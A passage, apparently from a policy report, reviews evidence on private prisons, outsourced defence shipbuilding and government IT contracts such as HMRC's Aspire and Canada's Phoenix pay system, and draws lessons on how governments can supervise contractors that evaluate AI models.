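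Men sent to private prisons served about 90 extra days, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 38 to 141. A simpler calculation that adjusted only for the men's recorded characteristics gave 85 days, so unrecorded differences between the men probably had little effect on the estimate.

Mississippi paid the companies for each occupied bed, so they earned more when a man stayed longer. A board of state employees decided when to release him, but it took his conduct in prison into account, and 46% of the men in private prisons received at least one conduct violation, against 18% in public ones. Adjusting for the men's backgrounds narrowed the gap to between 9 and 14 percentage points. Mukherjee could not use the timing method for this result because most of the new beds had opened before the conduct records began. The companies may have written up more violations to keep beds full. But private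 guards earned $35,000 a year, against $50,000 for public guards, and poorly paid guards in harsher prisons may have had more trouble. Public guards may also have let more violations pass. Whatever the reason, the extra days men served in private prisons cost the state about half of what it saved by contracting out.

It is unknown whether private prison changed the men's behaviour after release. Mukherjee estimates that it raised reoffending within three years by 1.7 percentage points, but the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 5.7 points to a rise of 9.1.

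Bayer and Pozen (2005), in *The Effectiveness of Juvenile Correctional Facilities*, had more precise results for young offenders in Florida, where the state, counties, non-profits and for-profit companies all ran facilities. They followed 5,322 young people for a year after release, and about half were found guilty of a new offence. The rate was 5.3 percentage points lower for those from state facilities than for similar young people from for-profit facilities, 6.0 points lower for those from non-profit facilities and 7.1 points lower for those from county facilities.

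For-profit facilities received harder cases, but adjusting for age, criminal record, neighbourhood and court district shrank the gaps by only 15% to 25%. Bayer and Pozen acknowledge that the officials who assigned young people to facilities may have known things about them that the records omit. The pattern also may not have lasted. Across 158 Florida facilities evaluated between 2003 and 2006, ownership had no detectable link to reoffending, although reoffending was lower at well-managed facilities.

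Each release from a non-profit facility cost the state $6,123 more than a release from a for-profit facility, but about $5,400 less than one from a state facility. Bayer and Pozen calculate that extra reoffending by people released from for-profit facilities cancels the saving over non-profits in the long run, even if the only cost of crime counted is locking the offender up again. This fits Glaeser and Shleifer's argument that non-profit managers gain less from cutting quality.

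### Private guards under a public warden

Brazil's results were the opposite. *Private Operation with Public Supervision*, by Cabral, Lazzarini and Azevedo, examines an arrangement in which the state builds the prison and guards its perimeter. A company provides the guards inside, food, health care and legal help. The warden, a civil servant, oversees the company's work.

Their 2008 conference paper covers 13 prisons in the state of Paraná between 2001 and 2006, seven public and six privately operated. After adjusting for differences such as crowding and how dangerous the inmates were, it found that the predicted probability of deaths was 41% lower in the privately operated prisons and the predicted probability of escapes was 99% lower. These percentages are uncertain because they rest on 65 yearly observations of rare events. Among prisons for convicted offenders, the privately operated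 ones also provided more medical appointments and about the same amount of legal help.

Cabral and colleagues also compared two prisons in Bahia with the same design and size. During 2003 and 2004, the public prison had eight escapes and eight assaults on staff, while the privately operated one had neither, though it did have a riot. The company paid its guards 60% less than the state paid civil servants. The private prison therefore did well on these measures despite low pay, contrary to what one might expect from the American evidence. Some of its advantage came from how little the public prison offered. Inmates at the public prison had 504 legal consultations, against 10,764 at the private one, because public attorneys were scarce and the company employed its own lawyers.

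Cabral and colleagues credit the public warden with preventing the loss of quality that Hart's model predicts. They recognise an obvious objection, which is that the company could bribe the warden to overlook cuts. Their answer is that a warden who values the job, and expects to lose it if poor conditions come to light, will refuse. In their model, the warden refuses when

w ≥ αC(1 − δ)/(δμ)

Here w is how much better off the warden is each month in the job than out of it. C is what the company saves each month by neglecting quality, and the warden receives a share α of that saving as a bribe. The weight the warden puts on next month relative to this one is δ, and μ is the monthly chance that neglect leads to the warden losing the job.

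As an invented example, suppose C is 100, α is 0.5 and δ is 0.9. If μ is 0.5, the job has to be worth about 11 a month more than the alternative. If μ is only 0.05, the difference has to be about 111, which may be more than the government will pay. The same reasoning applies to a warden who takes no money but prefers to avoid arguments with the company. Supervision therefore works best where journalists, prosecutors or human-rights groups are likely to expose failures.

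### Does the official on site make the difference?

The Brazilian data aren't enough to answer this directly, because every privately operated prison in the study had a public warden, so there were no similar prisons without one for comparison. The private prisons were also newer and held fewer people, and none in Paraná switched arrangements during the study. *Private Entrepreneurs In Public Services*, later work by the same researchers, examined Brazilian prisons that the state outsourced and then took back. It again found no evidence that quality fell under private operation, and suggested that on-site supervisors were a key reason. This makes new buildings a less likely explanation for the result, but it still doesn't isolate the supervisors' contribution.

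American prison contracts often require a government monitor on site, but *Can Imprisonment Be Cheaper?* (Kantorowicz-Reznichenko, 2015) reports that governments rarely provide one because of the cost. The federal contract prisons were an exception, with two monitors each, but their experience shows that monitors on site can still miss a serious failure.

These monitors worked through a monthly checklist of about 70 items. The seven items on health care were mostly administrative, such as checking that staff had properly fingerprinted inmates who had died. One prison went eight months without the full-time doctor that its staffing plan required, and the monitors marked it compliant on every health item throughout. The bureau's annual inspection team, which included a doctor, then found 11 deficiencies in health services, six of them repeated from the year before. The monitors told the Justice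 Department Office of the Inspector General that they were generalists without medical expertise. A health specialist at the bureau replied that they could have checked without it whether inmates had received basic examinations and vaccinations. So a better checklist would have helped, but assessing the quality of care required a clinician.

Sometimes the government itself sets a low standard by choosing to leave a requirement out of the contract, and a monitor can't enforce what was left out. At a prison in Reeves County, Texas, the bureau set no minimum staffing level for the first two years of the contract to save money. It added one only after a riot in 2009.

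HMP Birmingham in England, which the security company G4S had run since 2011, is a still clearer failure. English contracts are more demanding than American ones, and as Kantorowicz-Reznichenko explains, the state keeps supervisors on site and can withhold payment for poor performance. Yet in August 2018 the government had to take control of the prison after inspectors found widespread violence and drug use, and staff who were afraid of the prisoners. Peter Clarke, the chief inspector of prisons, blamed the officials who monitored the contract as well as the company. The case does not show that a public prison would have done better, since earlier that year Clarke had used the same emergency procedure for two state-run prisons, Nottingham and Exeter, as he did for Birmingham.

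The most plausible explanation for the difference between Brazil and these cases is authority. A Brazilian warden was in charge of the prison and would have had to answer for an escape. The federal monitors reported what they saw to managers elsewhere, who decided whether to act. In terms of incomplete-contract theory, a public warden gives the state some of the residual control rights even though it has contracted out most of the work. This explanation fits the cases, but nobody has tested it by giving supervisors different powers in similar prisons.

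### How much private prisons save

The evidence on cost is weaker than the evidence on quality. The federal contract prisons cost an average of $22,488 per inmate per year, about 8% less than the $24,426 at the bureau's own low-security prisons. The inspector general warned against concluding that the contract prisons were cheaper, because the inmates and programmes differed. The companies also received a fixed price and did not have to tell the bureau how they spent it, so nobody could compare the cost of medical care or food.

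Mississippi's law required a saving of at least 10%, including the cost of monitoring, but a company's promise in its bid does not show that the state saved that much. In Paraná, public prisons cost about 10% more per inmate than private ones, but that figure covers a single year. Many American comparisons leave out the cost of public oversight, which makes private prisons look cheaper than they are, and many also leave out the cost of public buildings, which makes public prisons look cheaper than they are.

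France removed the incentive to cut costs. Its government employs the guards and buys services such as meals and health care from companies, paying them their costs plus a profit. The services are better, according to Kantorowicz-Reznichenko, but between 1999 and 2003 these prisons cost 8% to 33% more than comparable public ones. A government that pays AI testers by the day to discourage shortcuts should expect somewhat higher costs too.

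### From prisons to AI evaluation

An AI evaluation contract leaves a similar gap, because it can specify the token budget but not how ingenious the prompts are. A supplier can most easily save on skilled labour, as prison companies could. Prison companies paid less than the state, but good AI testers can often earn more outside government than in it, so a testing company is more likely to save by giving the work to junior staff or by allowing its best people only a few hours on each model.

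A government could copy the Brazilian arrangement by putting one of its own testers in charge of a contractor's team, with the power to extend a run, demand a new approach or reject the result. That person would need experience running such tests, because an official with only a checklist could confirm the token budget but miss weak prompts, much as the prison monitors missed the absent doctor. Proposals to place state evaluators inside AI companies raise the same questions of skill and authority.

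Prisons are a poor guide to how long an AI testing contract will stay useful. Governments have run prisons for generations, and a standard on meals or staffing will still make sense in ten years, while a test of a frontier model can become obsolete within a year. Hart and colleagues' case for public prisons also depends on few improvements being worth paying for, so it does not apply directly to AI testing.

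Failures are also easier to see in prisons than in AI evaluations. People notice a riot or an escape, and a warden can expect to be blamed. A weak AI evaluation produces a low score that looks like good news, and if the model never causes visible harm, nobody may discover the mistake. In the Brazilian model this is a low μ, which gives a supervisor the least reason to resist the contractor. A government could raise μ by having a second team repeat a sample of the contractor's tests without telling the contractor or the supervisor which ones.

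## Coast Guard ships, British submarines and lost expertise

A government can put its own expert in charge of a contractor's work only if it still employs one. Two shipbuilding programmes went badly wrong after governments passed most of the management to private companies. The US Coast Guard hired a contractor partly because it was already short of experts. Britain's Ministry of Defence had plenty of submarine experts, but it cut their numbers and later needed American help to recover.

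### Letting the contractor choose the ships

By 2001, 86% of the Coast Guard's ships and aircraft had reached the end of their planned lives or would do so within five years. *Improving Government Procurement* (Brown, Van Slyke and Potoski, 2010) describes how the Coast Guard had until then replaced one type of ship or aircraft at a time, often buying from small regional shipyards. Its new programme, Deepwater, covered more than 90 cutters (the Coast Guard's larger vessels) and 200 aircraft, which would work together as a single system. In June 2002 the Coast Guard gave the job to Integrated Coast Guard Systems (ICGS), a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. The Coast Guard expected the programme to cost $17 billion over 30 years.

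The Coast Guard specified the results it wanted, and ICGS proposed the ships, aircraft and electronics to achieve them. Officials hoped for more innovation and less red tape. According to *Coast Guard* (2009), testimony by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), a more basic reason was that the service knew it lacked the experienced staff to manage such a purchase itself. But supervising ICGS would also require experienced staff.

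The companies also had a large part in judging their own work. Lockheed and Northrop decided whether to make each item themselves or invite other firms to bid. Contractor staff led the joint teams that worked out the designs, while GAO noted that government members acted as "customer" representatives. ICGS itself certified that some of the equipment met the contract's requirements.

### What the contract left open

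The contract had three layers. An umbrella agreement listed what the Coast Guard could buy from ICGS without inviting other bids. A separate order for each type of ship or aircraft set basic terms such as quantity and delivery dates. The joint teams settled most of the design as the work went on. If a design changed during construction, the yard could keep building while the two sides took up to 180 days to agree on a price.

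Some of this looseness was sensible, because nobody could specify a whole fleet 25 years ahead. But the order for the National Security Cutter, the largest ship in the programme, did not settle who had the final say over its structure, when an outside body had to check the design, or what would happen if it failed the check. In incomplete-contract theory, this means the order left the residual control rights unclear.

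Brown and colleagues model the relationship between buyer and supplier as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by letting the other down but both end up worse off if both do so. Each side can either act in good faith or do only what the contract requires. In their example, each side earns 3 if both act in good faith and 2 if both do the minimum. If only one side acts in good faith, it earns 1 and the other earns 4. Good luck then adds 2 to both scores, and bad luck adds nothing. A buyer that acted in good faith and scored 3 may have had a good supplier and bad luck (3 + 0), or a bad supplier and good luck (1 + 2). The buyer can't tell which from the result alone, so it needs people who followed the work closely.

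GAO's *Contract Management* (2004) found that the Coast Guard programme needed 264 staff, had money for 224 and had filled 209 posts. Fifteen people sat on three or more of the joint teams. Military staff moved on every three or four years, and the Coast Guard did not fund a post that would have let newcomers train alongside the people they were replacing.

The Coast Guard rated ICGS's first year of work at 87% and awarded it $4.0 million of a possible $4.6 million bonus, despite documented problems with cost, schedule and performance. The Coast Guard had a technical specialist monitoring the ships, but it left the specialist's comments out of the evaluation scores.

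### The patrol boats that failed

ICGS was supposed to lengthen 49 patrol boats from 110 to 123 feet, to keep them useful until replacements arrived. It converted only eight, whose hulls began to deform and in some cases breached. The Coast Guard first restricted how crews could use the boats, then withdrew all eight on 30 November 2006. The Office of Inspector General (2009) at the Department of Homeland Security, the Coast Guard's parent department since 2003, put the cost of the conversions at $87 million. The trade publication Washington Technology reported in *IG: Coast Guard not recouping on NSCs* (2009) that the Coast Guard was trying to recover money for these boats and for $3 million of small inflatable craft.

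A whistleblower had meanwhile complained about the boats' cables and electronics. The inspector general's *110′/123′ Maritime Patrol Boat Modernization Project* (2007) upheld two of the four allegations as breaches of contract. The contract required cables that give off little smoke in a fire, but about 85 cables on each boat did not meet this standard, although ICGS certified that they did. ICGS asked for an exemption in May 2004, and the Coast Guard granted one in December without finding out how badly the cables would burn. By then the Coast Guard had already accepted several boats.

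ICGS also installed electronics on the boats' exteriors that did not meet the contract's weather standards or had not been tested against them. In its paperwork, ICGS claimed that no weather requirements applied, but cited the standard that set them. The Coast Guard did not learn of the problem until July 2005, after it had accepted seven boats.

The other two complaints concerned poor quality that the contract allowed. For example, the contract required a video surveillance system but did not require it to cover the whole boat, so ICGS fitted four cameras that left blind spots. This looks like quality shading, although the Coast Guard considered the cameras adequate when combined with an intruder alarm.

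The inspector general concluded that the Coast Guard would have spotted the weather problem if it had reviewed the paperwork. That review would have taken staff time and ordinary care, but little rare expertise. The inspector general treated the hull failures as a separate matter, so the investigation is not evidence that a better-staffed Coast Guard would have prevented them.

### Taking back control

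In April 2007 the Coast Guard announced that it would take over the lead role from ICGS. It planned to invite competing bids for individual ships and aircraft. Coast Guard officials replaced contractor staff as leaders of the joint teams. The service also hired contracting specialists and arranged training for them with the Defense Acquisition University, which teaches officials how to buy military equipment. GAO recorded a new budget of $24.2 billion.

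A year after the takeover, the Coast Guard was still struggling to find enough in-house experts, according to Washington Technology's *GAO: More acquisition support needed for Deepwater* (2008). In 2009 it was relying on outside contractors for help with cost estimates, which a buyer needs to judge whether a price is reasonable. Four years after the takeover, GAO's *Coast Guard* (2011) found that the service had made progress but could still improve.

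### The cuts to Britain's submarine experts

Until the 1990s, the British Ministry of Defence drew up the initial designs for its nuclear submarines and managed their construction itself. RAND's *Learning from Experience* (2011), a study for the ministry, describes hundreds of government and navy engineers and designers working on the early designs. About 50 government overseers at the shipyard in Barrow, in north-west England, checked the construction, approved small changes and tracked costs and delays.

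The government came to believe that industry could do much of this more cheaply. The ministry also thought the shipbuilder had made excessive profits on the previous class, Vanguard. It abolished the overseers' organisation and the one that inspected finished submarines. The Royal Corps of Naval Constructors, which supplied many of the ministry's experts, stopped recruiting. Only two naval officers and two civilians remained at Barrow.

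In March 1997 the ministry signed a £2.4 billion contract with GEC Marconi to design the Astute class of attack submarines and build the first three. GEC Marconi had bought the Barrow yard but had never designed a submarine. The ministry called its approach "eyes on, hands off". The contract gave the company authority over the design and required it to pay any costs above a maximum price.

New submarine work had also become scarce. The yard laid the keel of the last Vanguard submarine in February 1993 and the keel of Astute in January 2001. Employment at Barrow fell from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. Many designers retired or changed careers, suppliers left the industry, and the remaining designers split their time between Astute and surface ships.

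The ministry did not discover how serious the problems were until 2002, more than five years after it signed the contract. By then the programme was over three years late and several hundred million pounds over budget. In the 2003 renegotiation, the ministry added about £430 million, and BAE Systems, which had absorbed GEC Marconi, bore about £250 million of the overrun. The contract price rose by another £580 million in 2007. In 2009 the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, put the cost at £1.35 billion, or 53%, above the original price and the first submarine at 57 months behind schedule, according to figures cited by RAND.

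The ministry turned to the American submarine builder Electric Boat for help. About 100 of its designers and managers worked on Astute, roughly a dozen of them in Barrow and the rest in the United States over a secure data link. They set up the design software, produced construction drawings and taught the yard newer building methods. An Electric Boat employee eventually became BAE's project director for Astute. The ministry increased its own team at Barrow to more than 30 people and took back authority over the design from the fourth submarine onwards. HMS Astute joined the navy in August 2010.

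### How a buyer loses its judgement

Submarine designers and managers learn by working on real submarines, starting in junior posts under people who have done it before. The U.S. Naval Institute (2012) published a warning that design, construction, testing and management skills atrophy unless an organisation deliberately maintains them. Written records help, but someone also has to recognise which old lessons fit a new project.

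When a ministry stops doing this work, its experts retire or leave and nobody trains their successors. British officials assumed skilled staff would move to the private sector along with the work, but many had already retired or changed careers. The shipyard also lost skills because it had no submarines to design.

A ministry with fewer experts is more likely to accept doubtful claims. British officials and GEC Marconi assumed that new design software would cut costs. They also believed that only four of the submarine's 13 major systems would be new, but ten turned out to be new or heavily modified. These mistaken assumptions suited both sides, and the ministry no longer had enough experienced people to challenge them.

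Mistakes then take longer to find. The ministry had four people at the yard and no effective system for tracking progress, so it could not see the delays building up and missed the chance to renegotiate early. Governments have lost expertise in much the same way by contracting out payroll and tax systems.

By the time the buyer notices a problem, it may depend too heavily on the supplier to leave. Coast Guard officials told GAO that they could not realistically drop ICGS without rethinking the whole programme, because ICGS had chosen the ships and aircraft. Britain had only one yard with recent experience of building nuclear submarines. The ministry's maximum-price contract was supposed to protect taxpayers, but the ministry still paid most of the first cost increase because it needed the submarines.

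The ministry's policy was to keep the minimum staff needed to remain an informed customer, but it set that minimum too low. Keeping the other 46 overseers from 1997 to 2003 would have cost about £28 million, assuming £100,000 a year each, so they would have paid for themselves by preventing 2% of the later overrun. Keeping hundreds of designers through a long gap between orders would have cost far more. RAND does not insist that Britain should have done so, but argues that the ministry should at least have allowed for the time and money needed to rebuild.

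More overseers alone would not have been enough, however. RAND doubts that the ministry could have done much even if it had known about the problems, because it had given GEC Marconi authority over the design. Officials also hesitated to demand changes, fearing the company would charge for them.

### How much did lost expertise matter?

Several other things went wrong with Astute. The contract paid the yard for installing pipes and cables, so workers installed them before the design was complete and had to rip them out later. The company's allowance for unexpected problems fell from £451 million in its first bid to £133 million in the contract. The ministry agreed a price below its own cost estimate, while officials worried that a new government might cancel the programme. Lost expertise can't explain that decision, because the ministry already had a better estimate.

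The design software would probably have caused trouble no matter who was in charge. Electric Boat had already learned that a general design package needs extensive changes before it can handle a submarine. The effects of budget pressure are harder to separate from those of lost expertise, because spending cuts after the Cold War contributed to both the smaller staff and the long gap between orders. RAND's account also relies heavily on interviews with people from the ministry and the shipyard, who were looking back on decisions that had turned out badly.

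Bad luck contributed to Deepwater's problems. The first National Security Cutter arrived in May 2008, 255 days late, and cost more than double the original estimate of $322 million. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had led the Coast Guard to ask for a larger and more capable ship, and Hurricane Katrina damaged the yard building it. Brown and colleagues could not determine how much of the result came from these events and how much from the two sides' behaviour. Neither event explains why the Coast Guard accepted false certificates for the patrol boats.

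The best evidence that in-house expertise helps is the Vanguard class, which Britain built within its approved budgets under close government supervision. But that is only one class of submarine, and it benefited from Cold War spending and a workforce with recent experience. Lost expertise made Astute's problems slower to discover and more expensive to fix, though it probably did not cause most of them.

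The Coast Guard's later record shows that taking back control does not guarantee success. Its next large ship, the Offshore Patrol Cutter, also ran late and over budget. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Coast Guard Cutter Procurement*, the government cancelled two of the first four ships in July 2025, and none had entered service by January 2026. The Maritime Executive's *GAO Repeats Criticism of the USCG Program to Build Offshore Patrol Cutters* reported that GAO blamed the Coast Guard for starting construction before the design was stable. The Department of Homeland Security disagreed in a letter quoted in WorkBoat's *Coast Guard's OPC program plagued by growing delays and costs*, saying the design had been 94% mature before it approved construction of a later ship in August 2025.

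Governments that build their own equipment have also failed, so state engineers need independent checks on their work too. A US Navy shipyard built the submarine USS Thresher, which sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, probably after a pipe joint failed. Britain's state-owned arsenal at Enfield designed the SA80 rifle, which was so unreliable that the government later paid the firm Heckler & Koch to rework it.

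### Keeping AI testers in practice

The Barrow yard went almost eight years between starting one submarine and starting the next. New frontier models appear every few months, so a government's AI testers need not wait that long for new work, but their knowledge goes out of date much faster than a submarine builder's. A government that bought all its evaluations from contractors for two or three years could end up with staff who had never tested a current model and could assess little about a contractor's work except its token budget.

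To stay an informed buyer, a government could have its own staff run some evaluations from start to finish each year, even if contractors could run them more cheaply. We can't estimate how many testers that would take from the thirty overseers at a shipyard, because the work is so different. Rebuilding a lost team could be awkward, because many of the people who could train it work for the companies it would oversee. Britain was able to borrow experts from an ally's submarine industry, and a government short of AI testers might seek help from another country's public testing body.

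## Government IT outsourcing and dependence on vendors

A firm that runs a government's tax or payroll system can learn more about it each year while officials forget how it works. The result is vendor lock-in, or dependence on a supplier that would be slow or expensive to replace. Britain's tax authority became locked in through a contract that gave it reliable service. Canada's government had a different problem, because officials launched an IBM-built payroll system before it was ready.

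### How the Aspire contract grew

In 2004 the Inland Revenue, then Britain's tax department, signed a ten-year IT contract called Aspire with Capgemini, whose main subcontractors were Fujitsu and Accenture. The department merged with the customs service in 2005 to form HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), and from 2006 Aspire covered the whole organisation. It came to include 650 IT systems, according to *Managing and replacing the Aspire contract* (Hodge, 2014), a statement by the then chair of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee.

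The department had assumed a cost of £4.1 billion when it evaluated Capgemini's bid. The National Audit Office's *Managing and replacing the Aspire contract* (2014) estimated that HMRC would have spent £10.4 billion by the contract's end in 2017. Merging the two departments' systems added £1.0 billion, extra projects and services £3.0 billion, and a three-year extension £2.3 billion. These additions account for the whole increase, so HMRC was mostly buying more work rather than paying more for the original work. But it bought the extra work without competition, and Hodge complained that it had spent £5 billion without checking whether other firms could do better, despite evidence that it was paying above market prices.

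By March 2014 the main suppliers had made £1.2 billion in profit, or 16% of what HMRC had paid them. HMRC thought this margin was normal for the industry. The National Audit Office replied that the contract's size made comparisons difficult.

HMRC originally had several ways to keep prices down, but it gave up many of them when it needed quick savings to meet its budget. In 2007 it lost the right to withdraw services from the contract. In 2009 it granted the suppliers exclusivity, promised them a minimum amount of spending, suspended its right to compare their prices with the market until 2011, and gave up some of its share of unexpectedly high profits. HMRC estimated that its renegotiations had saved £750 million by March 2014. It never evaluated the contract as a whole, so nobody can say whether those savings justified giving up these rights.

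The auditors concluded that HMRC also depended too heavily on its suppliers' technical knowledge between 2004 and 2012. It did not take back responsibility for the overall design of its systems, and for how their parts worked together, until 2012. A buyer without such technical knowledge will struggle to work out which parts another supplier could take over. From 2012 to mid-2014, HMRC held competitions for just 14 contracts outside Aspire, worth 3% of Aspire's annual cost.

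The service was good. The average HMRC employee lost 387 minutes of work to IT failures in 2013–14, down from 2,736 in 2007–08, and 95% of major projects since April 2008 had gone live without a serious incident. This success may have made the dependence easier to ignore. HMRC and Capgemini also changed the agreed scope, timing or budget of more than 80% of projects, which made it very hard to hold the suppliers to account.

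### Leaving Aspire

Changing suppliers was fairly cheap in 2004. The National Audit Office's *HM Revenue & Customs ASPIRE the re-competition of outsourced IT services* put the cost of procurement and transition at £75 million, about 2% of the projected value of the new contract, Aspire. That included contributions to the bidders' own costs, to keep enough of them competing. HMRC's budget for leaving Aspire was up to £700 million, though the two figures are not directly comparable because the second covers breaking up the contract and taking some of the work in-house.

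HMRC started by trying to learn what its subcontractors did. In January 2012 Capgemini agreed in principle to let HMRC manage Fujitsu and Accenture directly, but HMRC did not complete the change until January 2015, after MPs questioned it about the delay. That month the Public Accounts Committee's *Managing and replacing the Aspire contract report published* (2015) called HMRC "overly complacent" about the size of the task and concluded that suppliers had outmanoeuvred it at key moments.

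The National Audit Office's *Replacing the Aspire contract* (2016) describes a non-binding agreement of December 2014 to end all Aspire services by June 2017. Two months later, another department announced that it was extending its own IT contract. Capgemini argued that the government's position had changed, and asked to extend some services in return for releasing others early.

HMRC had planned to bring in up to 3,100 of the suppliers' staff, but ministers approved only the first stage and asked for other options. Under the plan it adopted, HMRC took eight of Capgemini's and Fujitsu's services in-house, bought replacements for five and left five with the existing suppliers until 2020. The old tax applications were among those that stayed with Capgemini.

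The first 228 staff and contractors moved in December 2015 to a company that HMRC had set up to take them on. HMRC needed them because people who knew its old systems were hard to replace, and other employers wanted them too. The company could offer them private-sector pay packages without setting a precedent for the civil service.

HMRC had to buy in much of the expertise it needed to become less dependent on suppliers. By April 2016 it had assessed 1,061 of its IT staff and found that, on average, they were not yet competent in a quarter of the skills their jobs required. It expected about 100 of the 240 people working on the exit to come from the private sector, and it hired the consultancy Bain & Co for between £5 million and £20 million.

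HMRC expected to save about £200 million a year by 2020–21, mostly by removing or reducing suppliers' profit margins and overheads. High switching costs can let a supplier charge well above the market price without losing the customer. If leaving costs £700 million, a department that looks five years ahead benefits only if it saves more than £140 million a year, which was a fifth of Aspire's annual cost. The £700 million included a large allowance for things going wrong, so the amount a supplier could overcharge was probably smaller.

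Taking services back in-house did not solve HMRC's technical problems. In March 2025, HMRC still rated the risks concerning its "technical health" and its "capacity and capability" red, its most serious rating, according to the National Audit Office's *HM Revenue & Customs Overview 2024-25* (2025). These ratings can't show how HMRC would have fared if it had kept the Aspire contract.

### Canada cuts its pay staff

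In 2009 the Canadian government began replacing the 40-year-old system that paid its 290,000 employees. In 2011 the department in charge, Public Services and Procurement Canada, hired IBM to adapt a commercial product called PeopleSoft into a new system, which the department named Phoenix. The department was also moving payroll staff from 46 departments and agencies into one centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. The two projects had a budget of $310 million (all figures in this case are in Canadian dollars), and the government expected them to save $70 million a year, mainly by employing fewer pay advisors.

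Pay advisors process pay and correct errors, which is complicated work in the Canadian government because it had more than 105 collective agreements with unions and 80,000 pay rules. By early 2016, the government had cut about 1,200 advisor posts and created 460 at Miramichi. Many of the experienced advisors did not move there.

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) reports that each pay advisor handled 184 employees' files before the move to Miramichi. The department expected each advisor to handle 200 after the move and 400 once Phoenix was running. By July 2015, it knew that advisors at Miramichi could manage only about 150 each, or 69,000 files in total. They already had 92,000, and the executives in charge of Phoenix went ahead with plans to send another 92,000.

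### Cutting the software and the tests

In 2012 IBM said that Phoenix would cost $274 million to build and introduce, but the government had approved only $155 million. The executives did not ask for more money. They worked with IBM to remove or postpone more than 100 functions, including processing requests for retroactive pay. They also cut staff and decided not to test some functions.

The auditors later checked 111 of the 984 functions that Phoenix needed at launch. Thirty were missing, and a fifth of the other 81 had failed their tests. The department never retested them or tested the whole system. It had planned a pilot with one department but cancelled it in June 2015 because Phoenix had major defects and rescheduling would have delayed the launch.

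Two outside firms reviewed whether Phoenix was ready. The executives hired S.i. Systems and approved its questions and interviewees, all of whom worked on the project. The firm concluded that Phoenix was ready, despite recording significant concerns about security and contingency plans. The Treasury Board Secretariat, a central department that sets pay policy, hired the consultancy Gartner, which warned that Phoenix might not pay people accurately or on time. Gartner recommended starting with a few departments with simpler pay while the old system ran in parallel.

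Gartner delivered its report on 11 February 2016, less than two weeks before the launch, and the executives did not consider its findings. Fourteen departments and agencies had also raised significant concerns. On 18 February the executives told their deputy minister, the department's most senior official, that everything was ready. He had no independent advice on the project.

Outstanding pay requests rose from 95,600 just before the Phoenix pay system's launch to 494,500 in June 2017, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017). About 51% of employees had an error in their 19 April 2017 pay. The government owed $228 million to people it had underpaid, while others owed it $295 million. It expected to spend $540 million over three years on repairs and to add nearly 1,400 staff, more than the 1,200 advisors it had cut.

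The department took four months to recognise that the problems were serious. It hired several consulting firms, including IBM, to help find the causes. Phoenix had about 200 custom programs that could have been producing errors, and by June 2017 the department had analysed six of them.

Quality shading is a poor explanation for Phoenix, because IBM quoted a price for a fuller system and government executives chose the cuts. However, the auditors were examining the department's conduct and not IBM's. More technical staff might not have helped, because many people had already warned that Phoenix was not ready. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada concluded that the executives did not understand the importance of those warnings, and nobody else on the project was in a position to tell the deputy minister. A government therefore needs experts who can reach the decision-maker without going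 through the project's managers.

By the end of 2025, pay accuracy averaged 98.4%, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026). But the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) reported that more than 233,000 pay transactions were overdue in September 2025. The government is replacing its Phoenix pay system with Dayforce, at an estimated cost of more than $4.2 billion. In January 2026 it cut three years from the schedule, partly to avoid the expense of running two systems for so long. In *Opening Statement of Karen Hogan, Auditor General of Canada* (2026), Hogan warned that the shorter schedule left much less time to fix existing errors and prepare departments.

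### How lock-in forms

Lock-in can develop without suppliers planning it, because nobody pays for documentation or because each custom feature makes the system harder to move. *As Government Outsources More IT, Highly Skilled In-House Technologists Are More Essential*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM by researchers who have worked with American state agencies, gives some small examples. One agency paid a firm to run online advertising for social services. The researchers spent months analysing a campaign before they learned that its name misdescribed how it bid for advertising space, which only one person at the firm had known. The agency also didn't own the data, so it had to ask the firm for a spreadsheet whenever it wanted something that wasn't on its dashboard.

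Proprietary interfaces, which only one company's products can use, create another kind of dependence. During the COVID-19 pandemic, states relied on single suppliers to make cards for new benefits, and some people waited weeks longer because those suppliers couldn't print fast enough. Major credit card companies offered to help but couldn't because the systems were closed.

Customisation can also leave a government dependent on two suppliers. IBM built Phoenix on Oracle software, and Oracle was due to stop supporting that version in 2018. The department had not planned for upgrades, and its many custom programs made upgrading harder.

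A contract can reduce each kind of dependence, but the state also has to do something to make the terms work.

| Source of dependence | Contract term | What the state still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Only the supplier knows how the system works | Documentation and training as part of the paid work | Check that another team can run the system from the documents |
| The supplier owns the code or data | State ownership, with regular copies | Employ people who can use them |
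| Proprietary interfaces | Open standards that any firm may use | Test whether a rival's product will connect |
| Long, exclusive contracts | Shorter contracts, and a right to withdraw services | Refuse to trade these rights for quick savings |
| High switching costs | An exit plan with agreed prices for the supplier's help | Keep the plan up to date and rehearse it |

HMRC's experience is the main reason to take the last column seriously. Its original contract protected it in several ways, but HMRC bargained those protections away.

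Shorter contracts have drawbacks too. From 2014 the British government told departments not to sign IT contracts worth more than £100 million, and not to extend existing ones without a compelling case. The Public Accounts Committee doubted that the limit was realistic for an organisation as large as HMRC, which had little experience of managing several IT suppliers. When several firms share the work, someone in government has to make their systems fit together.

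Canada's new contract requires Dayforce to keep all data in Canada, and Public Services and Procurement Canada says the contract remains valid after the American private equity firm Thoma Bravo's takeover of the company, announced in August 2025. But keeping data in the country does not make it easy to move to another supplier's system. Dayforce is also building nine extensions to handle Canada's unusual pay rules and will maintain them as part of its standard service. That should avoid the upgrade problem that Phoenix had, but Canada might have to replace the extensions if it changed suppliers.

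Aspire and Phoenix are only two cases, but *Digital Era Governance* (2006), by Patrick Dunleavy, Helen Margetts and colleagues, compared government IT in seven countries. It found that government IT tended to perform worse where large IT firms had more power relative to government, and Britain was the clearest example. Seven countries are too few to establish the cause, and weak IT management within government may explain both the poor results and the suppliers' power.

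### Experts lost since 2025

The British government's January 2025 *State of Digital Government Review* estimated that a contractor costs about three times as much as an equivalent civil servant. At that ratio, a contractor is cheaper only if needed for less than four months a year. But a government may still hire one for longer if it can't recruit at civil service salaries. Britain also makes poor use of the experts it has. The National Audit Office found in *Public services can benefit from government improving how it works with technology* that departments' commercial teams don't always involve their digital experts at the right time, and that programme teams often rush to award contracts before they fully understand what they need.

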